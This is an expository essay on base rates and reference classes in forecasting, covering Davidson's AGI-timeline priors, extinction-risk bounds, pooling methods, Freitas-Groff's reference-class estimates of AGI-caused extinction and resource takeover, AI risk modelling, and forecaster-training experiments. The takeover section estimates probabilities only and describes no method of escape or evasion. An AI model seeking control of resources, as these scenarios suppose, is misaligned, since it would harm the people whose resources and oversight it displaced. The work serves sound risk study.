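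Counting something that grows does change the ratio. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson found that the forecast rises from 20% to 71% if each researcher's year of work is a trial, because most of the researcher-years up to 2036 still lay ahead. The forecast also depends on the starting date. Counting calendar years from 1800 lowers it to 7%, while counting from 2000, roughly when people could first afford computing power comparable to a human brain's, raises it to 43%.

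### Davidson's repair of Laplace's rule

Davidson did this work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly update on the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used, and whether anyone had built AGI. He then asked what that person should have believed in 2021.

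Davidson argued that 20% is too high a probability of AGI by 2036, because Laplace's rule is far too optimistic at the start. It implies an even chance of AGI in the first year of research, when ambitious projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and 64 years of failure don't fully correct the error. The rule also ignores what the goal is. In a shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson remarks that it would make the same prediction about building a ladder to the Moon or touching a goat. He compares using it to guessing that a building which has stood for a month will stand for about another month, although we know that buildings usually last for years.

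His replacement has four inputs:

- The date from which failures count, usually 1956.
- What counts as a trial, at first one calendar year.
- The first-trial probability, 1/N, which is the chance of success on the first trial.
- The number of virtual successes, v, which controls how slowly the forecaster changes their mind. A higher v means a smaller change after each failure.

The prior for p is then a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(v−1) × (1 − p)^(w−1), where w is the number of virtual failures and v/(v + w) = 1/N. Each real failure adds 1 to w. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

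v/(v + w + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

When N = 2, setting v = 1 gives Laplace's rule and setting v = 0.5 gives Jeffreys's.

For yearly trials, Davidson's best guesses were N = 300 and v = 1. The chance of AGI in 2021 was therefore 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of no AGI from 2021 through 2036, a run of 16 trials, was 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379, or 95.8%. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

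The 64 failures had very little effect on this figure. Without them, the chance of success in a 16-year period would have been 5.1%. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving within a century and should not be surprised by 64 years without it. Davidson concluded that a forecast of 1% has to come mostly from a belief that AGI was extremely hard to begin with, not from how long researchers have tried.

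| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI within 100 years of starting | Chance by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.5% |

The other inputs matter less if trials are calendar years. Keeping 1/300 but halving v gives 3.6%, and starting the count in 2000 gives 4.8%. Technology progressed far less in a Bronze Age year than it does in a year now, so early years should count for less. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would cut the forecast to 0.2% if all years counted equally. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted for only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast was about 3%.

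### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson took his first-trial probability from four reference classes, so his estimate also faces the reference class problem. He gave the most weight to the class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and that experts consider feasible. A supplement to his report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists examples such as the periodic table, antibiotics, the atom bomb and the steam engine, which took 78 years on average. A similar time for AGI would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

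Davidson acknowledged that the list contains only successes. For that reason, and because he thought AGI might be harder than the things on the list, he divided his estimate by three, which reduced it to 1/300. The factor of three is a guess, since nobody had counted the failures. The durations are also rather arbitrary. The one for solar panels runs from an inefficient panel in 1881 to 2017, when solar panels supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity. Someone else could have chosen an end date decades earlier or counted the development as unfinished.

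His second class was technologies that transformed work and society. He counted only two, the farming and industrial revolutions, and assumed that such changes are more likely in years with more technological progress. This gave an upper bound of 1/130. He also considered the other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. Giving each a high chance of success would imply far more breakthroughs than people expect, so he capped the probability at 1/100. The fourth class, notable mathematical conjectures, had the best data and suggested about 1/170, but he thought it was the least relevant.

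Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and didn't use a formula to combine them. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. The estimates and bounds run from 1/3,000 to 1/50, a factor of 60, and the answer depends mostly on which of them is chosen.

Davidson also avoided high first-year probabilities because they can produce a large swing toward believing AGI is impossible, which he found implausible. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and otherwise gives it a 1 in 10 chance in the first year. After 64 years without AGI, the belief that it's impossible has risen to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 5.9%, compared with 6.3% for someone who started at 1 in 100.

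### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort when a field is growing quickly. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as a trial. He assumed that research fields typically grow by 4.3% a year, and estimated from the number of published papers that AI was growing by about 11%.

At that rate, one year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 count as roughly 159 ordinary years, and the next 16 as roughly 40. Starting again from 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 40/498, or 8%. Faster growth adds past failures, which lower the estimate, and future trials, which raise it, but with a starting point of 1/300 the future trials have the larger effect.

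Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI training run as a trial, which gave a central estimate of 15%. Computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so many trials would fit into the next 16 years. He gave half the weight to models that start counting only when training runs reached a scale comparable to the brain's, which removes most of the past failures. He averaged two assumptions about the cost of the most expensive run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than the lower figure.

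Davidson's overall estimate was a weighted average of the three ways of counting, with 10% of the initial weight on AGI being impossible. It gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Pessimistic inputs gave 1% by 2036, and optimistic ones gave 18%.

### Objections and replies

The model treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, thought this assumption "utterly wrong". The commenter doubted that a "first trial" makes sense, let alone that its probability has anything to do with later ones, and called the approach useless.

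Davidson agreed that the assumption isn't literally true. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many other things had to come first. So he also modeled AGI as several independent parts, all of which researchers must complete. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, and the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because the change moved probability from the early years, when success was unrealistic, to later ones. He argued that other reasonable models would change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he didn't consider the argument conclusive.

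That reply works only for a forecaster who has no idea how many parts remain. Suppose three independent parts were still missing in 2020, and Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance of completion by 2036. The chance of completing all three by then would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. The repeated-trials model is therefore reasonable for a forecaster who doesn't know what is missing, but someone who does know shouldn't use it.

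Davidson largely conceded that his inputs are subjective. He said that other people using the same framework would get different results, and he published a tool so they could try. This makes disagreements easier to see but doesn't show who is right. His reference classes are also so broad that he would probably have reached the same 1/300 with a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI.

A related worry is that the framework would give a substantial probability to anything, including the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replied that the inputs would be different for the stone. Alchemists started much earlier, no serious scientific field is looking for it now, and there is more reason to think it is impossible. The human brain, by contrast, proves that general intelligence can exist.

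The most serious omission is visible progress. The person in isolation hears that nobody has built AGI, but not whether the best systems can barely play checkers or can write working software. Davidson left this out on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust with other evidence. In 2021 he thought the state of actual AI systems should lower the near-term forecast, since they were still far from human ability in many areas. He calculated that if this evidence ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

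### The same question in 2026

Forecasts that do use the visible evidence now expect AGI much sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put their central estimates in the 2030s. That means roughly even odds of AGI by some year in that decade, while Davidson's central model gave 20% by 2100. The latest large survey of AI researchers in the review, conducted in 2023, has a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in the survey a year before.

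Definitions account for part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is an easier target than doing virtually any cognitive task. But Davidson's model also has no way to account for AI progress after 2020. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the yearly version will give a 10/379 (2.6%) chance of AGI by 2036. That is lower than the original 4.2%, mostly because fewer years remain, and it would be the same if AI had made no progress since 2020.

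Later forecasts could be wrong, and a change in other people's opinions can't refute an 8% forecast. Still, the isolated observer's forecast is of little use to anyone who can look at the systems themselves. Davidson himself said that the framework isn't useful where the evidence it leaves out is reliable and informative.

### Humanity's survival as evidence

Human extinction has also never happened, although *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have posed a constant annual risk of extinction throughout that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound on that risk of 3/200,000, which is about 1 in 67,000 a year or 0.15% a century. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a million.

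This bound is much more informative than any bound from 64 years of AI research because it is based on many more trials, but it depends on where the count starts. The genus *Homo* is at least two million years old, and counting from its origin makes the bound ten times lower, if the survival of earlier human species is relevant to ours.

Observer selection is a deeper problem. Anyone who examines the record will find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the world was, because otherwise they would not be there to examine it. The chance of surviving 200,000 years is 82% if the annual extinction risk is 1 in a million and 2% if it is 1 in 50,000. Survival therefore seems to favor the lower risk by about 45 to 1, but survivors would see the same unbroken record in either case.

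If 1,000 inhabited planets had the lower risk and 1,000 had the higher one, about 820 of the safer planets and about 18 of the others would still have people on them after 200,000 years. A survivor who knew these numbers, but not which kind of planet they were on, should be 98% confident that it was one of the safer ones. In this case, survival is good evidence of the lower risk despite the selection effect.

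Our situation is harder because we don't know that both kinds of planet exist. Perhaps all planets are safe, or all are dangerous, and some have survivors either way. Whether our survival is then evidence of safety depends on whether a theory becomes more probable when it predicts more observers like us, and philosophers disagree about that.

One reply to the selection problem is that, although selection explains why we find ourselves alive, it doesn't explain why we do so this late in our species' history. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000, few human populations would last beyond the first several thousand years, and most people who ever wondered about extinction would do so early, so a 200,000-year record of survival would be strange. This reply is weaker if a species needs about that long to produce people who study such questions, because everyone who asks would then have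 a long record behind them.

A better check uses evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. Craters on the Moon record impacts that couldn't have killed anyone on Earth. Fossils show that mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests an annual extinction risk of around 1 in a million. Other mammals are an imperfect reference class for humans, but most of them could have died out earlier without preventing anyone from studying their fossils. Their extinction rate is well below the upper bound estimated from human survival.

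None of this sets a low upper bound on new risks. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of nearly 4% on the annual extinction risk from them, even before allowing for observer selection. There have been no trials of an AI more capable than humanity. With n = 0, the rule of three gives no useful bound and Laplace's rule gives 50%, the first-trial probability that Davidson rejected.

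## Combining several reference classes and adjusting the result

A forecaster who can't find one good reference class can collect several imperfect ones and combine them. How to combine them depends on how the classes relate to each other, and using the wrong method can change the answer tenfold.

### Borrowing from a larger class

The insurer in the earlier example had records of 50 smoking cyclists, too few for a reliable death rate, and of 10,000 smokers, 1.2% of whom died within a year. A hierarchical model treats the smoking cyclists as one subgroup of smokers among many and moves their rate toward the rate for all smokers. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If s of the n people in the subgroup died, and the wider class has a death rate of m, the estimate is

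(s + k × m) / (n + k).

In effect, the insurer adds k virtual people who die at the wider class's rate. To find k, it estimates how much the death rates of other subgroups, such as smokers who jog, differ beyond what chance would produce. The less they differ, the larger k should be.

Suppose one of the 50 smoking cyclists died, a raw rate of 2%. If the true rates of subgroups typically differ from 1.2% by 0.4 percentage points, k is about 740 and the estimate is (1 + 8.88)/790, or 1.25%. If 100 of 5,000 had died, the raw rate would be the same but the estimate would be 1.9%, because a larger subgroup's own data get more weight. The insurer doesn't have to decide how large a class must be to be usable, though it still has to choose the wider class. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have a further problem because they have almost no comparable subgroups from which to estimate k.

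### Weighting classes by their record

When two classes give different rates, past data can show which deserves more trust. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight is proportional to

starting weight × probability of the past data if the model is right,

and the forecast is the weighted average of the models' predictions. Suppose one class implies a 1% chance of some event each year, another implies 10%, and the forecaster trusts them equally. The forecast is 5.5%. Twenty years then pass without the event. The chance of that was 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, under the first model and 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, under the second, so the weights become 87% and 13%. The forecast for the next year falls to 0.87 × 1% + 0.13 × 10%, or 2.2%. Davidson reweighted his ways of counting trials like this.

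The method leaves the forecaster's initial weights unchanged if the question is what a superhuman AI would do. Nobody has built such an AI, so the fact that none has destroyed humanity fits equally well with every class, whether the class implies a risk of 50% or 0.01%.

### Two ways of averaging

Without a record to go on, most people take some kind of average. The arithmetic mean of two probabilities is (p₁ + p₂)/2. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event are p/(1 − p):

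pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂).

The pooled odds convert back to a probability as odds/(1 + odds). For estimates of 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. For estimates of 4% and 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is 2.0%, about ten times the 0.20% from the geometric mean of odds. When both estimates are small and far apart, the ratio between the two methods' results is roughly half the square root of the ratio between the estimates. Here the estimates differ by a factor of 400, and √400/2 is 10.

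Very low estimates strongly affect the geometric mean, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out, while the arithmetic mean barely changes if one estimate falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% and the other stays at 4%. Whether that is a strength depends on where the low estimate comes from. Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which is far too high, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. But if one surveyor gives a house a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it 1 in 10 trillion, the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 3 million, which wrongly suggests that the house is safe to sleep in.

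*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean, partly because it keeps probabilities consistent. Three experts agree that exactly one of A, B and C will happen. Each gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, each pooled probability should be one third, and the arithmetic mean gives that. The geometric mean of odds gives about 32.5% for each, which adds up to about 97%. A forecaster can rescale the three numbers to add up to 100%, but then the probability of A depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C.

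The geometric mean did better than the arithmetic mean in a test on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with an average squared error of 0.116 against 0.122. But the forecasts in that test ranged only from 1% to 99%, so it doesn't show how to pool 4% with 0.01%. It also pooled the opinions of people who had each considered the whole question, rather than estimates from reference classes.

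Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives the correct probability. The arithmetic mean is correct when the numbers belong to alternative cases, only one of which applies. For example, a claim about "Cambridge" might have a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the correct probability is 55%. The geometric mean of odds is correct in narrower circumstances, such as when two sources start from even odds, have independent evidence, and both report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies.

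Combining reference classes is closer to the Cambridge example. A forecaster thinks that AI may turn out like a new dominant species or like earlier inventions, and doesn't know which. That favors the arithmetic mean, with each class weighted by the probability that it is the relevant one. Even advocates of the geometric mean make an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. The fit isn't perfect, because AI could resemble both classes in part, or neither. An arithmetic mean is also easy to inflate, since adding one class with a rate of 50% and a weight of 10% guarantees a result of at least 5%, whatever the rates of the other classes.

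### Adjusting for the case at hand

A base rate, pooled or not, leaves out whatever is particular to the case. Bayes' rule adds it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the event were going to happen, divided by how probable it would be if it weren't. Suppose a forecaster starts from a 4% risk of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 24, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 24, or 11%. A forecaster who starts from 0.4% and sees the same evidence ends at 1.2%, so a tenfold disagreement over the base rate is still about ninefold after both have updated.

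Forecasters can multiply the ratios from several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent given the outcome, and they must count the starting probability only once. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. If both started from 50%, each found evidence of 3 to 1 against, and the combined probability is 10%. If both started from 10%, each found evidence of 3 to 1 in favor, and the combined probability is 50%.

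A forecaster can't adjust a base rate for a feature that the reference class already includes, because the rate already reflects it. Someone who takes a base rate from asteroids may raise it because an AI, unlike an asteroid, could pursue goals. That argument doesn't work if the base rate comes from the effect of humans on other species, since humans pursue goals too.

### Freitas-Groff's classes for AI catastrophe

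*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the fullest attempt to apply such methods to AI catastrophe. It uses dozens of figures in six reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction, and the share it would come to control of the resources otherwise available to humans. Such control needn't be a disaster if people benefit from how the AGI uses those resources. Freitas-Groff meant the results as priors, to be updated with likelihood ratios for arguments about AI itself.

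The table gives his weighted means for a fifty-year period, with the arithmetic mean first and the geometric mean of odds second.

| Class | What he counted | Extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Extinctions after humans or invasive mammals arrived; land and biomass under human control | 6.7% / 0.52% | 6.0% / 0.014% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks, nuclear war and others | 0.0054% / 0.00037% | none |
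| States and corporations | Their share of spending, jobs, assets and citizens | none | 20% / 29% |
| Past inventions | Threatening inventions that caused extinction; major ones that transformed society | 3.9% / 2.8% | 14% / 9.2% |
| AI systems to date | Reported AI incidents; work that machines could automate | 0.07% / 0.14% | 31% / 56% |
| Product defects | Recalls and withdrawals of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% / 0.06% | none |

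Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class because people who worry about AI already use this comparison, and because most arguments for the danger are about intelligence in general and so should apply to animals too. But humans wiped out other species through hunting and disease, which may have little to do with how an AI would cause harm. People also design AI, whereas the species that humans wiped out had no part in designing humans. How suddenly AI arrives may also matter, since humans seem to have killed off 62% to 80% of large animal species in the Americas and Australia, where they appeared abruptly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia.

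His class of known threats includes only risks that someone has estimated from data or physics, in some cases by extrapolating from the distribution of casualties in smaller events. The class belongs in the collection because extinction is hard to bring about by any means, and because the case for AI risk, like the case for most alleged threats, rests largely on argument. He expects the figure to be too low for AI, since killing everyone by accident is much harder than doing it on purpose. The figure also depends on what the arrival of AI is like. The table compares AI's arrival to a fifty-year period in which a biological attack or a large asteroid impact might happen. If it is more like the attack itself, the mean is 0.12%, more than twenty times higher.

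States and corporations are the only agents so far that might count as smarter than any individual. American governments spend the equivalent of 44% of the country's output, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. But a company's assets belong to its shareholders, and people may hand over resources more readily to an organization of people than to an AI.

The class of past inventions contains almost no information about extinction, though it might seem the most natural class to use. Under one of his definitions, about nine categories of invention could have looked like a threat to humanity, and none caused extinction. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimate is 0.5/(9 + 1), or 5%. This is the shrinkage formula with m = 50% and k = 1, so all of the 5% comes from the prior. A forecaster who used m = 1% would get 0.1% from the same history. Counting about 81 individual inventions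 instead of nine categories lowers his estimate from 5% to 0.6%. The estimates for transforming society rest on more evidence because some inventions did transform it, though he concedes that the chance of a transformation is an odd proxy for a share of resources.

He considers AI systems to date the least informative class for extinction. The incident database he used contained at most a few dozen fatal cases, and fewer than ten on the most reasonable count. He fitted several statistical distributions and extrapolated them to eight billion deaths. A normal distribution gave an annual probability of zero and a heavy-tailed one gave up to 0.01%, but none of the distributions passed a test of fit. The figures for automation come from consultants' forecasts of how much work machines could do, so they describe expectations more than history.

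There is good data on product defects, but no clear definition of which ones count as catastrophes. Within fifty years of production, 59% of car models have been subject to some recall, and 8% to a recall involving a risk of death. The estimated chance of dying from defective meat is only about 2 in 10 billion. An AI defect that kills everyone is much rarer than a faulty brake light, but on some views any serious defect in a superhuman AI would be fatal.

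### Why the answers differ so much

Depending on how he combined the classes, Freitas-Groff estimated the probability of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and the share of current human resources that AI would control at between 5% and 60%. The overall mean for extinction is 3.75% with arithmetic pooling, more than a hundred times the 0.032% with geometric pooling.

Much of the rest of the spread comes from deciding which species to include in the species class. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, so counting only humans gives a 50% risk. But other apes are intelligent too, and as far as he knows none of them caused extinctions. Dividing by the eight living species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing by about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. Dividing avoids relying on the single most destructive example, but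 humans are also the most intelligent example, and an AI that outclassed humans might resemble them more than it resembled other primates.

A simplified version of his calculation shows the two choices working together. It uses only the two classes that he weights most heavily, gives them equal weight, and keeps the known threats at 0.0054%:

| Risk from the species class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
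|---|---|---|
| 50% (humans only) | 25% | 0.73% |
| 6.25% (average great ape) | 3.1% | 0.19% |
| 0.11% (average primate) | 0.06% | 0.02% |

The highest result is about a thousand times the lowest, and no new fact about AI separates them.

The estimate also depends on how fast an AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to exterminate the megafauna, so an AI that acted at the pace of a biological species would cause almost no extinctions in its first fifty years. If the pace depends on the amount of computation instead, an AI could fit the equivalent of all human prehistory into that time. He gives the two assumptions equal weight in his fifty-year estimates.

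The geometric mean also needed adjustments. A single estimate of zero would make the mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next-lowest figure. One entry, the risk that the vacuum of space collapses, is 10⁻⁶⁶⁰ a year. At equal weight, it would pull the mean of the 16 annual risks in its list below 10⁻⁴⁰, but he reports a mean of about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

Some of the figures for AI control can't be right. The arithmetic mean for the share of the economy that AI systems would run is 31%, but the estimates behind it range from 52% to 69%. Across all classes, he reports a mean share at fifty years of 16% with arithmetic pooling and 26% with geometric pooling. Yet his geometric mean for the share that AI eventually controls is 3.3%, and no class has a fifty-year figure higher than its eventual one. Unless he changed the weights, the 26% must be a mistake, and the correct figure is at most 3.3%.

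Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and non-academic, says he sometimes plays "a bit fast and loose" with his models, and asks readers not to treat the numbers as final. He chose the weights by judgment and invites others to change them in his spreadsheet. His main conclusion is that the historical record fits a wide range of probabilities.

The exercise is still useful because it shows what someone has to assume to reach a given forecast. Only the fate of other animals after humans arrived gives an extinction risk well above 10%, so anyone who relies on history for a figure like 50% has to explain why that case should outweigh the others. Someone who argues for a figure below 0.01% has to dismiss both species and inventions, or trust the geometric mean. His finding that AI is much more likely to take control of resources than to cause extinction holds under both pooling rules, so the apparent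 errors don't overturn it. It is also unsurprising, because humans, states and some inventions have all taken over large shares of the world's resources without causing human extinction. Averaging the classes only helps if at least one of them is relevant to AI.

### Combining models and experts

More recent work on AI risk tends to avoid pooling estimates of the final outcome. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a scenario into parts, such as the number of criminal groups that attempt a certain cyberattack, how often they try, their chance of success at each step, and the damage. They estimate each part without AI, relying heavily on base rates. Then they ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and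 answer again. A computer then draws values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to get a distribution of total damage.

Murray and colleagues ran a small check of the base rates by sending twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging for base rates of cyberattacks, which have a long history without AI. The method applies less well to the scenarios that most worry Freitas-Groff's readers because, as its designers acknowledge, losing control of an AI has no baseline.

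Breaking a scenario into steps also creates the problem of how to combine their probabilities. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time when the steps are independent, but 50% of the time when the same AI ability decides all five. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that most current models assume independence even though AI abilities tend to improve together. Modeling the correlations is laborious, since five quantities have ten pairwise correlations and ten quantities have forty-five. One tool for this is the copula, a function that describes how several uncertain quantities vary together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends copulas for failures that spread from one AI agent to others.

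Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who largely agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, forecasters should be more confident in them, and if the answers differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter. Two models may also differ widely on the expected damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which is often all a decision requires. But agreement is weaker evidence when the models overlook the same things. The participants thought many current methods give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only a fraction of the ways things could go wrong.

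Few experts understand both AI and fields such as biological weapons, so some researchers have tried simulating them with language models. Jackson and colleagues report that the models' estimates can correlate closely with human ones. They also consider it circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI systems are, and the human estimates are themselves unverified.

Jackson and colleagues point to Bayesian model averaging in climate science, epidemiology and meteorology as a model for combining forecasts. Weather forecasters can adjust their weights every day, when they find out whether it rained, but AI risk modelers have no catastrophes to check their forecasts against. For now, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing how much a model's output changes when its uncertain inputs do. In the two-class calculation above, counting all primates as intelligent species, instead of only humans, lowers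 the arithmetic mean from 25% to 0.06%.

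## Experiments on forecasters: base rates and structured analogies

People choose the classes and weights in such calculations, so it matters how well they use base rates. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1970s. Since 2011, researchers have also tested whether teaching forecasters to use base rates makes them more accurate.

### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which participants read short personality sketches of people supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals. Some participants were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. For each sketch, participants gave the probability that the person was an engineer.

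By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer should be 5.44 times higher in the group with 70% engineers than in the group with 30%, whatever the sketch contains, because (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44. For example, if a sketch fits engineers twice as well as lawyers, the right answers are 82% and 46%. Participants in the two conditions gave essentially the same probabilities. They used the base rate when they had no sketch, but they answered 50% when given a sketch with no information about either profession.

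Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge by resemblance, asking how much the person sounds like an engineer and forgetting how many engineers there are. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972) reported this tendency in both naive and sophisticated participants.

In another well-known problem, a taxi is involved in a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the taxis are blue and 15% are green. A witness who is right about colors 80% of the time says the taxi was green. Most people put the chance that it was green at about 80%. But out of 100 taxis, the witness would correctly identify 12 of the 15 green ones and mistake 17 of the 85 blue ones for green, so the chance is 12/29, or about 41%.

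Later researchers disputed how general the error is. Counting taxis, as above, makes the answer easier to see, and several experiments have found that people reason better with counts than with percentages. People also give more weight to a base rate that looks like a cause, such as one company's drivers having most of the accidents. It now seems that people often give base rates too little weight rather than ignoring them. Some critics also raised the reference class problem, since a real taxi can be classified by many things besides its color.

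That objection matters for forecasting because forecasters have to find a reference class and its base rate themselves, whereas the experimenters gave participants both.

### The Good Judgment Project

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five university teams forecast political and economic events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It randomly assigned its volunteers to different kinds of training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years.

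The first year began with 2,246 people. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and their average age was 36. Some received no training. Others spent about 45 minutes on an interactive probability course, which taught them to consider reference classes, average estimates from models, polls and experts, extrapolate trends, and watch for overconfidence and other biases. A third group took a course on scenarios, which taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change.

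Forecasters then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before the end of 2011. The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives a score of 0.5.

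Training in probability improved accuracy in both years. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the experiment and includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. The training changed over time but always took less than an hour.

| Year | Untrained / trained forecasters | Untrained score | Trained score | Improvement |
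|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 / 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 / 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 / 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 / 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

This is a good result for an hour's work, but a small change in absolute terms. On a yes-or-no question, giving the correct answer a 54% chance scores 0.42, and giving it a 56% chance scores 0.38.

The four results also overlap, because many forecasters came back each year and stayed in the same group. Among newcomers, the gains were 10% in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth, and none was statistically significant at the 5% level. The newcomer groups were small, so this doesn't show that the training failed to help them.

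Selecting the best forecasters and putting them in teams together helped more than training. In the second year, the researchers formed teams from the 60 best performers of the first year and called them superforecasters. On questions open for at least a month, their average score in the first week was 0.25. People working alone averaged 0.42 with training and 0.46 without it.

### Did the base rates do the work?

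Random assignment shows that the course as a whole helped, but not which part of it did, because everyone who learned about reference classes also learned about averaging, trends and overconfidence.

The scenario course emphasized assumptions, causes, and best and worst cases. Chang and colleagues found that it improved scores by 11% in the first year, about as much as the probability course. Mellers and colleagues analyzed a larger sample and found a modest advantage for the probability course. The scenario course did warn against predicting too much change, which is close to telling people that most things stay as they are. Even so, any training that makes people slow down and question their first answer may provide much of the benefit.

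Training also made people update their forecasts more often. By the third year, trained forecasters made 4.3 forecasts per question and untrained ones made 1.9. Chang and colleagues estimated that the extra updating accounted for part of the benefit of training in the first and third years. Mellers and colleagues still found a benefit from training after adjusting for how early and how often people forecast.

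If base rates were the main reason for the improvement, training should help most when a question has just opened and there is little news about it. Mellers and colleagues raised this possibility and compared scores at different times. For people working alone in the second year, the advantage of training was 0.04 in a question's first week and 0.02 in its last, as expected. But among forecasters in teams, the trained ones did slightly worse than the untrained ones in the first week, 0.40 against 0.38.

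More direct evidence comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes for the principles they had used. They ticked "comparison classes", the course's name for reference classes, in 580 of 6,714 explanations. Forecasts with this box ticked had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts with any box ticked and 0.49 for forecasts explained by untrained forecasters. Of the ten principles, this was the only one with a statistically significant link to better accuracy.

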